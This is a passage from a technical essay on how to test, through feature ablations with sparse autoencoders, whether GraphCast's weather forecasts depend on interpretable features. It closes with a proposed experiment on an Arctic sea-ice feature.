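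so $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and −1 when the neuron takes the opposite statement's value. A backup that switches on only after a loss should produce a bend or a jump as the dose changes. Instead, the contribution of a later unit $r$ was close to a straight line, $E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them by opposing the key neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. They had selected units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth, so these counts don't tell us how common such opposition is.

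Zeroing is also hard to compare across storms because it gives a different dose in each. Suppose a storm feature has an activation of 5 in a strong storm, 2 in a weak one, and 1 on a calm date. Zeroing it gives a dose of −1.5 in the strong storm and −3 in the weak one, so the edit is more extreme in the weak storm relative to that storm's own signal. Restoring the calm value, as Gu and Last did, gives a dose of −1 in both.

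Beylich and colleagues trained translators that turn GraphCast's intermediate states into weather maps. An experimenter can use these to look for compensation by decoding how much each later layer changes the pressure, with and without the feature. If removing the feature shifts the later layers' changes in the direction opposite to the removal's direct effect, the small total effect understates the feature's role.

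It may be hard to find a single component responsible for the compensation and remove it too. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how neurons in a language model's last MLP layer responded when one attention head was removed. In one case, the 1,000 most responsive neurons accounted for about half of the total change, with smaller changes spread over many others.

Removing more features doesn't always have a larger effect. In the truth-probe experiment, Tiwari and colleagues found that the share of flipped answers peaked when they removed about 96 features and then declined, because the features added last pushed the answer the other way. If features in a group have opposite effects, removing them all can leave the forecast nearly unchanged even though it uses every one of them. Testing subgroups separately would reveal the opposing effects.

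### Routes around the edit

When an experimenter edits one feature of a sparse autoencoder and adds the reconstruction error back, that error passes to the later layers unchanged. Any part of the sea-ice signal that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct therefore survives the edit. The error can be large. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the normalized mean squared error was 21%.

Some of that error consists of ordinary directions that the autoencoder missed. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the hidden state and a remainder. Autoencoders trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on clinical text left less of the linearly predictable error than general-purpose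 ones did. The direct check for GraphCast is to train an ice probe on the error vectors alone. If the probe succeeds, an autoencoder trained only on polar nodes might capture more of the signal.

A deleted signal can also return through GraphCast's edges. Suppose an edge's hidden state picks up the sea-ice signal from its sending node at layer 7, and the experimenter then deletes that signal from every node after layer 8. At layer 9, the message along that edge still depends on the edge's state, so it can put the signal back into the receiving node. The forecast may then seem not to depend on the feature. MacMillan and Ouellette edited only the nodes, as did Gu and Last, so any small effects in their experiments might be underestimates.

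A probe on the node states after layer 9 would show that the signal had returned, but not where it came from. To find the source, the experimenter can probe the edge states, then replace them with values from another date as well and see whether the signal still returns. A regional test needs only a small share of the edge states. The grid-point states that go straight from the encoder to the decoder are also worth probing.

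In a rollout, GraphCast can recompute the removed information at each new step from its latest input. Editing every step, as Gu and Last did, prevents this after the edited layer, but the earlier layers still run on unedited states. If a feature is removed at layer 8, earlier layers may already have used it in every step of the forecast. Repeating the test at an earlier layer would check for this, and an experimenter could use the autoencoders that Liu and colleagues trained at all 16 layers.

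### States that no weather produces

An edit can also exaggerate a feature's importance by creating a hidden state unlike any the network has processed. Suppose GraphCast represents the time of day as a position on a circle, with midnight at $(1, 0)$ and 6 a.m. at $(0, 1)$. Replacing the first number of the 6 a.m. state with its midnight value gives $(1, 1)$. Each number is normal on its own, but the point lies outside the circle and corresponds to no hour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single coordinates eventually produces such states unless the natural ones fill a box lined up with the axes. The paper also shows that three common ways of editing language models moved the states away from their natural distribution.

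That isn't always harmful, since the later layers may ignore the direction in which the state has moved. But Grant and colleagues give an example in which an unnatural state produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. Their small network assigns a state to class A if its score is positive, and one of the units that feed the score computes

$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

This unit is zero for every natural state of both classes. Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class-B state $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit then outputs 0.5, which makes the network classify the state as class A. An experimenter would think they had found how the network recognizes class A, but this unit plays no part in recognizing real examples. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited state back to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states,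 the effect disappeared.

An experimenter can run a similar check on GraphCast. For each edited node, they would measure how far its state is from the closest unedited state at the same node, month and hour in other years, then compare that with the usual distance between unedited states. If the edited states are much further away, the experimenter should repeat the test with values from a real date. Using a simpler measure, Tiwari and colleagues report that removing their most influential group of features took away 5.7% of the hidden state's length on average. This measure is useful, but even a small edit can move the state in an unnatural direction.

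Testing the edit at several strengths also helps. If the change in predicted temperature grows steadily while the edited values stay within their natural range, the network probably also responds to that feature in ordinary weather. If nearly all the change appears outside that range, the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary forecasts. Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can have no effect in one context and change the answer in another, so a test in one season isn't enough.

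### Damage to something else

Removing a feature often removes part of whatever correlates with it, so erasing vorticity can damage a forecast that uses only pressure. The experimenter can detect this by refitting probes for other properties as well as the target. Bal uses a related measure on toy networks, the ratio of the fall in the target to the average change in the other features. If a vorticity probe's $R^2$ falls by 0.6 while those for pressure, temperature and humidity fall by 0.5 on average, the ratio is 1.2, and the edit was hardly specific to vorticity. If the others fall by only 0.05 on average, the ratio is 12, and the edit was much more specific.

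An ablation that does more damage hasn't necessarily removed the right features. In the puzzle-solving networks of *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removing autoencoder features did more harm than removing probe directions. But removing the features that the researchers had ranked as important did about as much harm as removing randomly chosen ones.

### What each combination of results supports

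In the table below, a probe score is high if it clearly beats a baseline without access to the hidden state, such as a prediction from location and date. An ablation effect is large if it exceeds the effects of matched controls. The refitted score is measured on edited states from dates used to fit neither the probe nor the edit.

| Original probe | Ablation effect | Refitted probe | Permitted conclusion |
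|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | At baseline | The forecast depends on what the edit removed. The property's name is justified only if correlated properties and unnatural states don't explain the damage. |
| High | Large | Still high | The forecast depends on the removed direction. Whether it needs the property as a whole is untested. |
| High | No larger than controls | At baseline | Later layers probably don't need the linearly readable property for this measure, unless something compensates or the property takes another route. |
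| High | No larger than controls | Still high | None about the property, because the edit didn't remove it. |
| At baseline | Large | At baseline | The forecast depends on the direction, but the label is unsupported. |
| At baseline | No larger than controls | At baseline | There is no evidence that the forecast uses the property. A nonlinear representation remains possible. |

### A proposed test of the sea-ice features

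Nobody has yet run an ablation to see whether GraphCast's forecasts depend on its sea-ice features. The test proposed here is for the Arctic one, feature 1710.

A good measure would be the 24-hour forecast of two-metre temperature over the Barents and Kara Seas from January to March. In winter, open seawater stays near its freezing point, while the air over thick ice can be 20 or 30 degrees colder. The ice edge in these seas varies widely from year to year, so the date and location alone aren't enough to predict where the ice is. Days when wind carries cold air off the ice are the most informative. That air warms quickly over open water but not over more ice, so the present temperature is a poor guide to the next day's. In July, ice and water have similar surface temperatures, so the same edit should have much less effect.

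Before any ablation, the experimenter should check that the feature still follows the ice in this region after subtracting the average seasonal cycle from both. If it doesn't, the test can stop there. Arctic ice has shrunk over the decades, so the experimenter should compute the average from recent years or remove the trend first. Otherwise the feature could appear to follow the ice merely because both have changed over time.

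The main edit would replace the feature's activation at every node in the region with its value from one earlier date, in the same month and at the same hour. That date should have unusually extensive ice if the test date has unusually little, or the reverse, but near-surface temperatures should be as similar as possible. The temperatures should match closely because GraphCast receives temperature as an input, and the forecast might depend on it alone. If no earlier date comes close to meeting these conditions, ice and temperature vary too closely together in the record to separate their effects, and the experimenter can only report that the forecast depends on one or the other. Replacing the feature with its average for the month is a useful second edit.

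The experimenter would make the edit after layer 8 in all four six-hour steps and write down the expected sign of the change in advance. Putting open-water values into an icy date should warm the forecast, and the reverse swap should cool it. The signed change is a better main result than the error against ERA5, but the experimenter should report both.

As controls, the experimenter would choose 19 features that are active at the same nodes in winter but don't vary with the ice from year to year, and would scale each control edit to the length of the target edit. Jiang's comparison with 200 random directions of similar variance would take a manageable amount of compute for single six-hour forecasts. The two seas cover fewer than 200 of GraphCast's mesh nodes, with about 1,500 incoming edges, so storing the edge states is practical.

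After the edit, the experimenter would refit linear and nonlinear ice probes on the node states at layer 8 and every later layer, on the autoencoder's error and on the edge states. The probes would be fitted to dates before 2018 and tested on later ones. The baseline is a probe given only the location, the date and the temperature at two metres. If the effect is small and any refitted probe still beats this baseline, the result falls in the table's fourth row and is inconclusive. The experimenter would then have to remove the remaining copies of the ice information too, or edit an earlier layer.

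The test dates should fall after 2017, when the training data for this version of GraphCast end. Ice anomalies can last for months, so ten forecasts from one winter amount to far fewer than ten independent tests. If each of the nine winters from 2018 to 2026 had an even chance of showing an effect in the predicted direction, the probability of all nine doing so by chance would be 1 in 512.

The experimenter should also repeat the test with the best-matching features from Liu and colleagues' five layer-8 dictionaries. When two dictionaries divide a signal differently, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* fits a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's features to the contribution of the first dictionary's feature, then removes that sum.

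If the temperature-matched swap moves the forecast in the predicted direction by more than all 19 controls, and the edited states look like natural ones, the forecast of winter temperatures in these seas depends on the feature. That result would support the name "sea ice" much better than a shared seasonal cycle does. If the effect appears only without temperature matching, the forecast probably depends on temperature instead. A null result wouldn't be surprising, because the present temperature, the location and the date may already give GraphCast most of what it needs for a one-day forecast.
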